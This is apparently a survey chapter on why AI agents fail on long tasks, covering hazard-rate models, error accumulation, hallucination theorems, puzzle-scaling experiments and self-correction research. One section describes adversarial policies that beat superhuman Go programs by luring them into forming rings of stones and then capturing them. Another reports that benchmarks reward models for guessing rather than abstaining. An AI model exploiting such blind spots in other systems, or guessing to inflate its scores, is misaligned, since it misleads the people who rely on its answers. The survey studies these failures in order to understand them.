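This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. To find the horizon for any success rate p, set S(t) equal to p, which gives t = −ln(p)/λ. Dividing one horizon by another removes λ:

T_p / T_q = ln(p) / ln(q)

The 80% horizon is therefore ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third. An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks of some length gets through three in a row 51% of the time, so its 50% horizon is about three times that length. The 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon, or about one seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could thus do tasks of about three hours at 80% reliability, but tasks of less than nine minutes at 99%. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

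If time horizons double at a steady pace, each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time. Ord estimated about two years per nine, based on the seven-month doubling time that METR had reported. His estimate gives a timescale for what Karpathy calls the "march of nines".

Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would predict less than 1%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but under a constant hazard rate, doubling the length squares the chance of success rather than halving it.) People may have been better at repairing mistakes, but Ord pointed out that mixing people of different ability would produce the same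 pattern.

Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, usually near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. As models improved over the years, λ fell, meaning they failed less often per minute, but k hardly changed.

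For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate implies more success on very long tasks than a constant rate does, but a shorter 99% horizon. The ratio of the horizons at success rates p and q becomes (ln p / ln q)^(1/k), so with k at 0.6 the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon. The agent with the ten-hour horizon could then do only half a minute of work at 99% reliability. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long, or roughly ten minutes in this example. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". A reliability limit inferred from measurements at 50% therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

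### How errors behave on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors accumulate when a task needs no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of its runs would have had no mistakes after 15 turns.

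To find out why accuracy per turn was falling, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers in the conversation. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused part of the decline. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning. Models are trained to continue text with what is most likely to come next, and a record full of errors makes further errors more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost little accuracy from length alone, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy.

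Self-conditioning makes a system that has made an error more likely to make another. This matters in the two-state model, where the system needs a good chance of recovering from errors, but not in LeCun's formula, where the first error ruins the answer.

The effect disappeared in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Versions of Qwen3 with this training were as accurate at turn 100 when the record of their earlier answers was completely wrong as when it was correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training rewards success rather than likely continuations, or that the models ignore their earlier answers, since their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the record also helped models without this training, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

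The researchers then gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could not get past six words. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and permanent, its error rate would be about one in 10,000 per word. These models date from 2025, and Sinha and colleagues present their findings as observations about current models, not properties of transformers.

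In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's errors are consistent. If the right answer is C and the model always picks B, its error is all bias. If it picks a different option each time, much of its error is variance. The researchers asked several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, each question at least 30 times and calculated how much of the total error came from variance.

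This share rose with the length of the reasoning, on both science questions and programming tasks. Harder questions take longer to answer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. Larger models were more accurate at every difficulty level. Their errors also became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

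Repetition can reduce random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to the 32 they tried, but bias stayed the same. They warn that averaging is often impractical for agents, which cannot undo an action in the world and try it again. For example, a laboratory agent that has used up a sample cannot repeat the experiment, whereas a mathematician's assistant can restart a calculation at any time.

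### Voting on a million steps

The million-move Towers of Hanoi solution by Meyerson and colleagues shows how far repetition can go. Their voting formula for a single step, raised to the power of the number of steps, s, gives the chance of finishing without an error:

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

Here p is the chance that one call gets a step right, and k is the required lead in votes. With p at 99.9%, a system that didn't vote would have practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes raises that chance to 99.9%. A lead of four is enough for a billion steps, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total cost therefore grows only slightly faster than the length of the task, whereas the cost reading predicts an explosion.

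The method works only if each call handles few steps. If each step is right with probability p, a call that performs m steps gets them all right with probability p^m. At 99.9% per step, only about one reply in 22,000 would get 10,000 moves right, and the wrong replies would seldom match each other. Voting would therefore need an impractical number of replies to settle on an answer. Sinha and colleagues had a similar problem on their task, where majority voting on whole answers brought only marginal gains.

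The system must also recognize when two answers are the same. A move in the puzzle names a disk and two pegs, so a program can look for exact matches. But two sketches of the same proof may have almost no sentences in common. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but the judge would add its own errors. Extending the method to the ideas and plans that come before execution is future work, though early trials in which agents themselves split up long multiplications were promising.

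Voting also requires mostly independent errors. In two preliminary runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step was wrong in both. But in the full solution, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict, unless the system discarded suspicious replies. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Length was useful for flagging errors in this task, but in research a long answer may just be thorough.

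### Proofs that false answers are unavoidable

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that no training method can eliminate all hallucinations. Their proof, like that of a similar theorem by Mohsin and colleagues, uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

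The proof begins with a list of all the models in some class that a computer could enumerate, including every stage of their training, and a list of all possible questions. The models' answers form a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. The proof then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something different from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something different from model 2's answer, and so on down the diagonal, so every model on the list is wrong at least once.

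The result becomes stronger if we define the correct answer to each question as one that no model up to that point on the list has given. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, so each model makes infinitely many errors. Larger models and better prompts don't help, because the list already includes them.

The argument's weakness is that its "correct answers" are whatever the models did not answer, and nobody has a reason to ask those questions. The proof also gives no error rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger version of the theorem, but argues that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, model 21 may be wrong on every question from the 21st onwards and still give fewer than one false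 answer in a million.

Xu and colleagues also list specific problems on which models must sometimes fail. If P differs from NP, one of these is satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect this example, since P versus NP is still open. They conclude that nobody should rely on language models for safety-critical decisions without outside aids such as databases or human control. That may be good advice, but the theorem supports it only weakly, because it doesn't show that errors are common in any particular use.

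### Facts that appear only once

A statistical theorem applies more directly to the false answers that users see. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that models that have learned to predict text well must hallucinate at or above a minimum rate, even if all their training data is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

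The theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who worked out how to estimate the probability of things one has never seen. If a fifth of the birds in a sample are the only ones of their species, about a fifth of the birds seen later will belong to species missing from the sample. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many others never appear. The model has learned the general form of a birthday statement, so when a birthday is missing from the data it fills in a date anyway, which is wrong 364 times in 365.

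In the formula of Kalai and colleagues, the error rate is at least

sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training facts that appear once, E the number of possible wrong answers, N the number of training examples, and δ a measure of miscalibration. A calibrated model's probabilities match the facts, so that statements to which it gives a 70% probability are true 70% of the time. For birthdays, with sr at 20% and 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18% minus δ.

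Ordinary training to predict text keeps δ small, because a model with badly scaled probabilities could improve its predictions just by rescaling them. But a finished product need not stay calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. Their theorem also doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time, so it gives no reason to expect another architecture trained for the same goal to do better.

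The theorem has limited relevance to discovery. A new mathematical result is absent from the training data, but it follows from things already known, so it is not arbitrary. Research also relies on many arbitrary facts, such as a measured value or the contents of an obscure article. A model is likely to make these up, but a researcher can usually look them up.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers persist after further training because most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 10% sure of an answer will score higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three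 attempts.

They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c then expects to score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 60% sure would lose three points on average by answering, so it does better to abstain. If this explanation is right, some of the remaining errors come from what developers reward, and they could reduce them without changing the architecture.

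### Abstaining and checking

The bound for arbitrary facts doesn't apply to a system that can decline to answer, because it doesn't have to name a birthday it doesn't know. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a small test of this approach. Three older OpenAI models were told to abstain when they lacked evidence, and a separate mechanism could withhold their answers. They gave false answers to 0–4% of 50 questions, but two of the models also declined to answer 10% of the questions they could have answered.

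Abstaining is more of a drawback in research than in customer service, because a system that replies "I don't know" to every open problem makes no errors but discovers nothing. Abstaining also requires the system to recognise when it is unsure, and it may misread a definition without registering any doubt.

A system that checks its answers can keep trying without releasing its failed attempts. The diagonalization proof also doesn't apply, because it defines the correct answers based on what the models answered, and a proof checker fixes in advance what counts as correct. A system that releases only proofs accepted by a sound checker may fail on infinitely many problems, but it never releases an invalid proof.

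The number of tokens needed to get a correct answer depends on how often the system checks its work. Under the most pessimistic version of LeCun's formula, with permanent errors in 1% of tokens, a system that wrote 1,000 tokens and checked only at the end would need about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million tokens, to get one correct answer. If it could check every 100 tokens and rewrite only the part that failed, each part would take 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole answer about 2,700 tokens. The number of tokens needed would then grow in proportion to the answer's length instead of exponentially. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between language models with and without a verifier, not between language models and some other design.

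This calculation assumes that the checker never makes a mistake and that every part can be checked separately. A proof in Lean comes close to meeting both conditions, but an argument in ordinary prose or a plan for an experiment often meets neither. If the checker accepted one in ten faulty parts, about 15% of the accepted parts would be wrong, and an answer made of ten parts would be entirely correct only 20% of the time.

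## Experiments with harder, reworded and adversarial problems

Theorems and error formulas don't fully establish how trained models behave, so researchers also test when real systems fail. They enlarge a problem without changing its rules, reword it without changing its answer, or have an opponent search for the system's weaknesses.

A failed test shows a limit of one model. It suggests a limit of the transformer architecture only if the failure persists in larger models, after different training, and when the model can use tools such as a calculator. Researchers can test only the models that exist at the time, so results on the same task across successive models are often more informative than any single experiment.

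### Longer multiplications

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and earlier models on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum. Each task repeats a few simple operations, so the researchers could make it harder by making it longer. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones, according to Dziri's blog post *Faith and fate* (2023). Giving it examples with every step written out raised its three-digit score to 92%, but its accuracy on the most complex problems stayed near zero.

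Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. Training on written steps gave the same result. They also kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, in two runs that cost $50,000 and $40,000, and saw no improvement on larger problems.

The models were more often right when the same partial calculations had appeared in their training data. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers came after at least one mistake in the written steps. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were largely matching patterns instead of carrying out the procedure.

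Dziri and colleagues also proved that accuracy must decay if a model recovers from an error only by luck. Their proof uses the same long-run formula as Miranda's two-state model, but with a tiny repair rate because of that assumption. The assumption is poor for a model that checks its steps. The theorems about single passes don't explain the failures either, since Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can in principle express all three tasks.

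Newer models can multiply longer numbers before they fail. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without writing any reasoning, most now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but leading models still fail at five digits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, smaller ones collapsed at four, and all failed at fifteen. This pattern fits the impossibility reading, except that different training improves performance on multiplication.

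*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) explains what the training has to achieve. Counting from the right, digit k of a product is

c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10

where r_{k−1} is the carry from the previous column and s_k adds up every product of two digits whose positions sum to k. A middle digit therefore depends on digits scattered across both numbers. A transformer with standard training did not learn to gather them all. One trained with a method called implicit chain of thought, which gradually removes the written steps from the training examples, did. Tools can extend the range much further, and not only for transformers. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), two other kinds of network learned to use a tool on five-digit additions and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly.

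### Puzzles that grow until the model fails

The best-known experiment of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which gave models four puzzles that could be made larger: the Towers of Hanoi, swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and restacking blocks. The researchers ran 25 attempts at each size and let the main models write up to 64,000 tokens. Every reasoning model's accuracy dropped to nearly zero beyond some size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Towers of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and began to fail at eight disks, which takes 255.

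Two results looked more serious than ordinary mistakes. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the complete solution method in the prompt did not help, even though the models then only had to carry it out.

The number of moves only partly explains when the models fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi, but it failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. If so, part of the collapse reflects a lack of training examples.

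Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, which made three main objections. The first is that some river puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, it is impossible to get everyone across, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures. The objection is right, but it doesn't apply to the failure with three pairs.

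Lawsen also blamed the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen acknowledged that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, and attributed this to models cutting their answers short. Some outputs did break off with a remark about not making the list too long. But stopping early can't explain invalid moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error at around move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with twelve.

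The third objection matters most for research. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran few trials, and the models may have remembered the program, which is a textbook exercise. Still, a model that can write the program doesn't need to list 32,767 moves by hand. A system that divides up the work can also do the task, as Meyerson and colleagues' million-move solution shows. The Apple experiment is good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures when they worked alone and in one go, but weak evidence that they could not solve the problem.

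### How many exact steps a model can follow

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tried to measure the difficulty at which unaided reasoning fails. In their main puzzle, a model has to turn one ordering of 8 to 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. The difficulty is the smallest number of swaps needed, up to 60. A patient person could solve any of them by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 17–42% of the time on their own and 76–94% of the time with access to a program that finds exact solutions. Even with the program, they made errors when formatting requests to it or copying its answers.

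The "horizon" is the number of swaps at which a model's accuracy falls to 50%. It ranged from 19 to 31. Guo and colleagues explain the decline with an error rate that rises as the solution gets longer. For GPT-4o, they estimate an error rate of 2% at the start, plus another 0.1 percentage points with each step. The chance of getting through d steps without an error is then at most

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

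which reaches 50% after 22 steps. For a user who needs 95% reliability, the horizon is only about two steps.

Urging the models to reason at greater length raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, and telling them how many swaps they needed raised it by four to seven. Guo and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 ideal solutions, which raised its accuracy by 0.9 points. They take this as support for an "architectural ceiling" that training cannot lift.

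That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. It depends on further training of one small model, and the researchers tested no design without attention. They also calculate that attention can carry far more information than the puzzles require. The horizon rises with size, from 20 swaps for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 28 for the 70-billion one. In a curve fitted to four open models, the horizon grows as the 0.16th power of the number of parameters, so doubling it would take a model about 76 times as large. Four models are too few to establish such a law, but the pattern looks more like a limit that much larger models can extend than a fixed ceiling. Size and architecture alone also would not have predicted that o3-mini would have the longest horizon of all, ahead of its larger relative o3. It probably did so because of the way it searches for solutions while reasoning.

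### The same problem in other words

Models can also fail when problems are changed without being made harder. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 primary-school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, fell from 87% on the originals to 79% on the new versions, while GPT-4o stayed at 95%. Most of the drops across the 25 models were small, and critics who used a different statistical test found them insignificant. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their test but accept that the critics' result follows from the critics' assumptions.

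Accuracy dropped much more when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted those five from the total. The table gives accuracy with new names and numbers, accuracy with an irrelevant clause added, and the second figure divided by the first, the kind of robustness ratio Rabanser and colleagues use.

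| Model | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40% | 16% | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79% | 22% | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 30% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 63% | 0.66 |
| o1-preview | 93% | 77% | 0.83 |

Within the Gemma family, larger models were more accurate but no more robust by this ratio. The most robust model was OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from size and how much from training. Some of the added clauses are also ambiguous. In one problem, the solver must find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might well subtract the donated ones too.

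Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 count against this as a claim about transformers in general, but a model could prove a theorem and still be misled by an irrelevant sentence. The strongest model in this test, o1-preview, dates from 2024 and scored 77%. Neither the proofs nor the old scores show how the models of late 2026 would score on the same test.

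*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the wider evidence, much of it on models from 2023 to 2025. It describes models whose answers change with the order of the information, the framing of a question, or irrelevant details. Newer models such as o1-mini pass many standard tests of working out what another person believes, but small changes to those tests still cause errors.

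The survey classifies some failures as "fundamental", meaning that they are usually intrinsic to the architecture, but it also attributes many of them to biased training text, the next-word prediction objective and feedback from biased people. Its clearest architectural cause is that each position in a transformer can use only what comes before it, which encourages order-dependent mistakes whatever the training data. In Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, Song said that scaling alone was unlikely to fix every reasoning failure, and that progress might need new architectures or better training for robustness. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute went further in the same article and said that "we've basically found the limits of transformers". However, Nanni was speaking from the philosophy of mind and cited no experiment that separates the effects of the transformer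 from those of its training.

Classifying failures by cause is also less reliable than it looks. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared how AI models and native speakers of eleven languages judged the same answers. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. The raters agreed closely on whether an answer was right (0.85 to 0.93) but weakly on what kind of mistake it contained (0.05 to 0.35). In two cases a translation had lost an essential clause, so the model solved a different problem and the grader recorded a reasoning failure.

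### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

An adversary looks for situations in which a particular system fails, whereas those school problems were not worded with a particular model in mind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

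The adversarial program beat KataGo even though it loses to human amateurs. Its main strategy is to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring, a danger KataGo misjudges. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Go should be a favourable case for robustness because the rules are fixed, an opponent has few ways to interfere, and KataGo plays far better than any person. KataGo also learned by playing against itself. This can miss some weaknesses, though it should help expose them, because a copy of KataGo has the same blind spots and is unlikely to exploit them.

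Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For one, KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to the program's training. The improved program no longer lost to the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat it, mostly with variations on the same attack. For another, they alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The resulting program beat every earlier adversary but lost 81% of its games to a new one, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

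The third defence was to change the architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged large rings. A transformer can connect distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go at the level of top professionals. It lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. The original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, also won 2.5% of its games against a version that used less computation per move. In a discussion of the research summary *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer said the attack on the transformer still exploited the same weakness to rings.

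This is one of the few experiments in which researchers changed the architecture and the failure remained. The result is evidence that the transformer isn't specifically to blame, and it fits the broader hypothesis that something in deep learning causes such failures. Tseng and colleagues think learning by self-play is a likely cause, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

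A search for new discoveries can exploit a model's weaknesses, even though unsolved problems aren't designed to do so. If a system produces thousands of arguments and keeps the one that a second model rates highest, the second model is in the same position as KataGo. The more arguments the system tries, the more likely it is to find a flawed one that the second model rates highly. A sound proof checker doesn't accept invalid proofs, so the danger is greatest in fields where another neural network has to do the checking.

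### Whether more thinking time helps

KataGo looks ahead by examining possible continuations. Letting it examine more positions per move makes attacks less successful but does not stop them. Wang and colleagues' adversary still won 72% of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay any person.

The benefit of examining more positions varies a great deal between attacks. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round defence did so when the program examined 512 positions per move, and it won only 4% at 4,096. Against the December 2023 version of KataGo, another adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions, according to *Beyond the Board*. But Tseng and colleagues trained a further adversary against the stronger May 2024 version, and it won 56% of its games at that higher setting.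 A defender who adds thinking time may therefore need to add more when the attacker adapts.

Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o suggests that reasoning before answering makes a language model more robust to irrelevant information, though the two models also differ in other ways. Shojaee and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving models with and without long reasoning the same total number of tokens. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles but worse on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds of model failed on the hardest puzzles, however many tokens they had.

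## Experiments on whether models can correct their own mistakes

Errors do not have to accumulate if a system repairs them quickly enough. Miranda's two-state model does not specify the repair rate, so researchers have to measure it.

The experiments differ in how much help the model gets. In intrinsic self-correction, the model sees only its own answer. In other experiments, it gets a hint that something is wrong, or a verifier tests the answer and reports the result. Help matters because a model reviewing its work can also change right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy rises only if it fixes more answers than it spoils.

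### Review without help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on primary-school word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

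Earlier researchers had reported large improvements from self-correction, but some of them used software that checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the reviews once the answer was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's common-sense score rose to 89.7%. Random guessing would also improve under this rule, and nobody has an answer key for an open research problem. Huang and colleagues also tested a debate among three copies of a model. With nine responses in total, the debate reached 83.0% on word problems, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

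These results are for models from 2023. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found that unaided review now usually helps, though the gain varies widely. On satisfiability puzzles, review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On difficult expert-written questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of just over one percentage point. A model can check its solution to a satisfiability puzzle by putting the values into the formula, but it has no comparable check for an expert's question. The paper compared reviewed answers only with single first answers, so it does not show whether voting would have gained more with the same amount of computation.

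### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that training could make a model's review of its own answers raise accuracy instead of lowering it. They told Gemini 1.5 Flash that there "might be an error" in its solution to a mathematics problem, whether or not there was one. Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

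To teach a model to correct its own mistakes, Kumar and colleagues trained it on examples of successful corrections. The model learned to correct the mistakes in the examples, but not the different mistakes it made after training. It also tended to leave its first answer unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt produced the same tendency, because a model can get full reward by answering well the first time and then changing nothing.

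Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards good second attempts while keeping the first attempts close to those of the original model, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus proportional to

(score of second attempt) − (score of first attempt)

The training rewards the model for correcting a wrong answer and penalizes it for changing a right answer to a wrong one. After this training, the model's accuracy was 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second.

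Most of the change came from the model spoiling fewer right answers. It changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The trained model still corrected just one in seven of its wrong answers. The network's design stayed the same, so the earlier harm from reviewing answers was a result of training. The experiment doesn't show why the correction rate stayed low.

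Reasoning models learn to backtrack less directly, through training that usually rewards only the final answer. A chain of thought that makes a mistake and recovers gets the same reward as one without mistakes, while one that leaves the mistake uncorrected gets nothing. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by the Qwen3 reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

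Such phrases don't always lead to a repair. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), more than 90% of the reflections that reasoning models write after reaching a first answer confirm it, including when it is wrong. This count leaves out repairs a model makes before its first answer, so it understates how much backtracking helps.

### The same error in someone else's words

When a model misses an error, it may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these cases by planting the same error in two places. In one version, a user's message contained the error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, it stood at the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model had to continue from there. Tsui defined the blind spot as

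1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At this rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own reply.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. The clearest comparison comes from Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without written reasoning. Without reasoning, it correctly answered 4.5% of the problems with a planted error. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning on reasoning instead raised it to 89.4%. All three figures come from the same network, so its architecture did not prevent these corrections.

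Tsui traced the blind spot to the examples developers use to train models after text prediction. In ordinary datasets of these examples, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hmm", while in two datasets written by reasoning models it contains between 30 and 170. Training a small Llama model further on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even on mathematics, although fewer than 2% of the examples were mathematical. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was more optimistic about ordinary models, finding that several open models not trained for long reasoning also repaired errors planted in their chains of thought.

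However, Tsui's test is limited evidence about real mistakes, for two reasons. Every problem contained an error, so the scores don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The planted errors were also easier to recognise than the models' own. When Tsui presented errors that models had really made as a user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. "Wait" may do little for errors that a model can't recognise even when they are attributed to someone else.

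### When checking is easier than solving

A Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, because a solver may have to search through many arrangements while a checker only has to look for repeated digits. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. If a model checks better than it solves, it can improve its results by producing many answers and keeping those that pass its check.

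Lu and colleagues measure the benefit as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share that were correct before checking. If a is the solver's accuracy, T the share of right answers that the checker accepts and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

If the model that succeeds six times in ten had a checker that accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, about 82% of the accepted answers would be correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker accepted 90% of the wrong answers too, there would be no gain.

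In tests with 37 models, having a model check answers helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less with questions of fact, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. A checker accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking.

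Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work again. Lu and colleagues suspect that, while solving the problem, these models had already caught the errors they could recognise. If so, most of the remaining errors are ones the models don't detect, and these still accumulate as the work gets longer.

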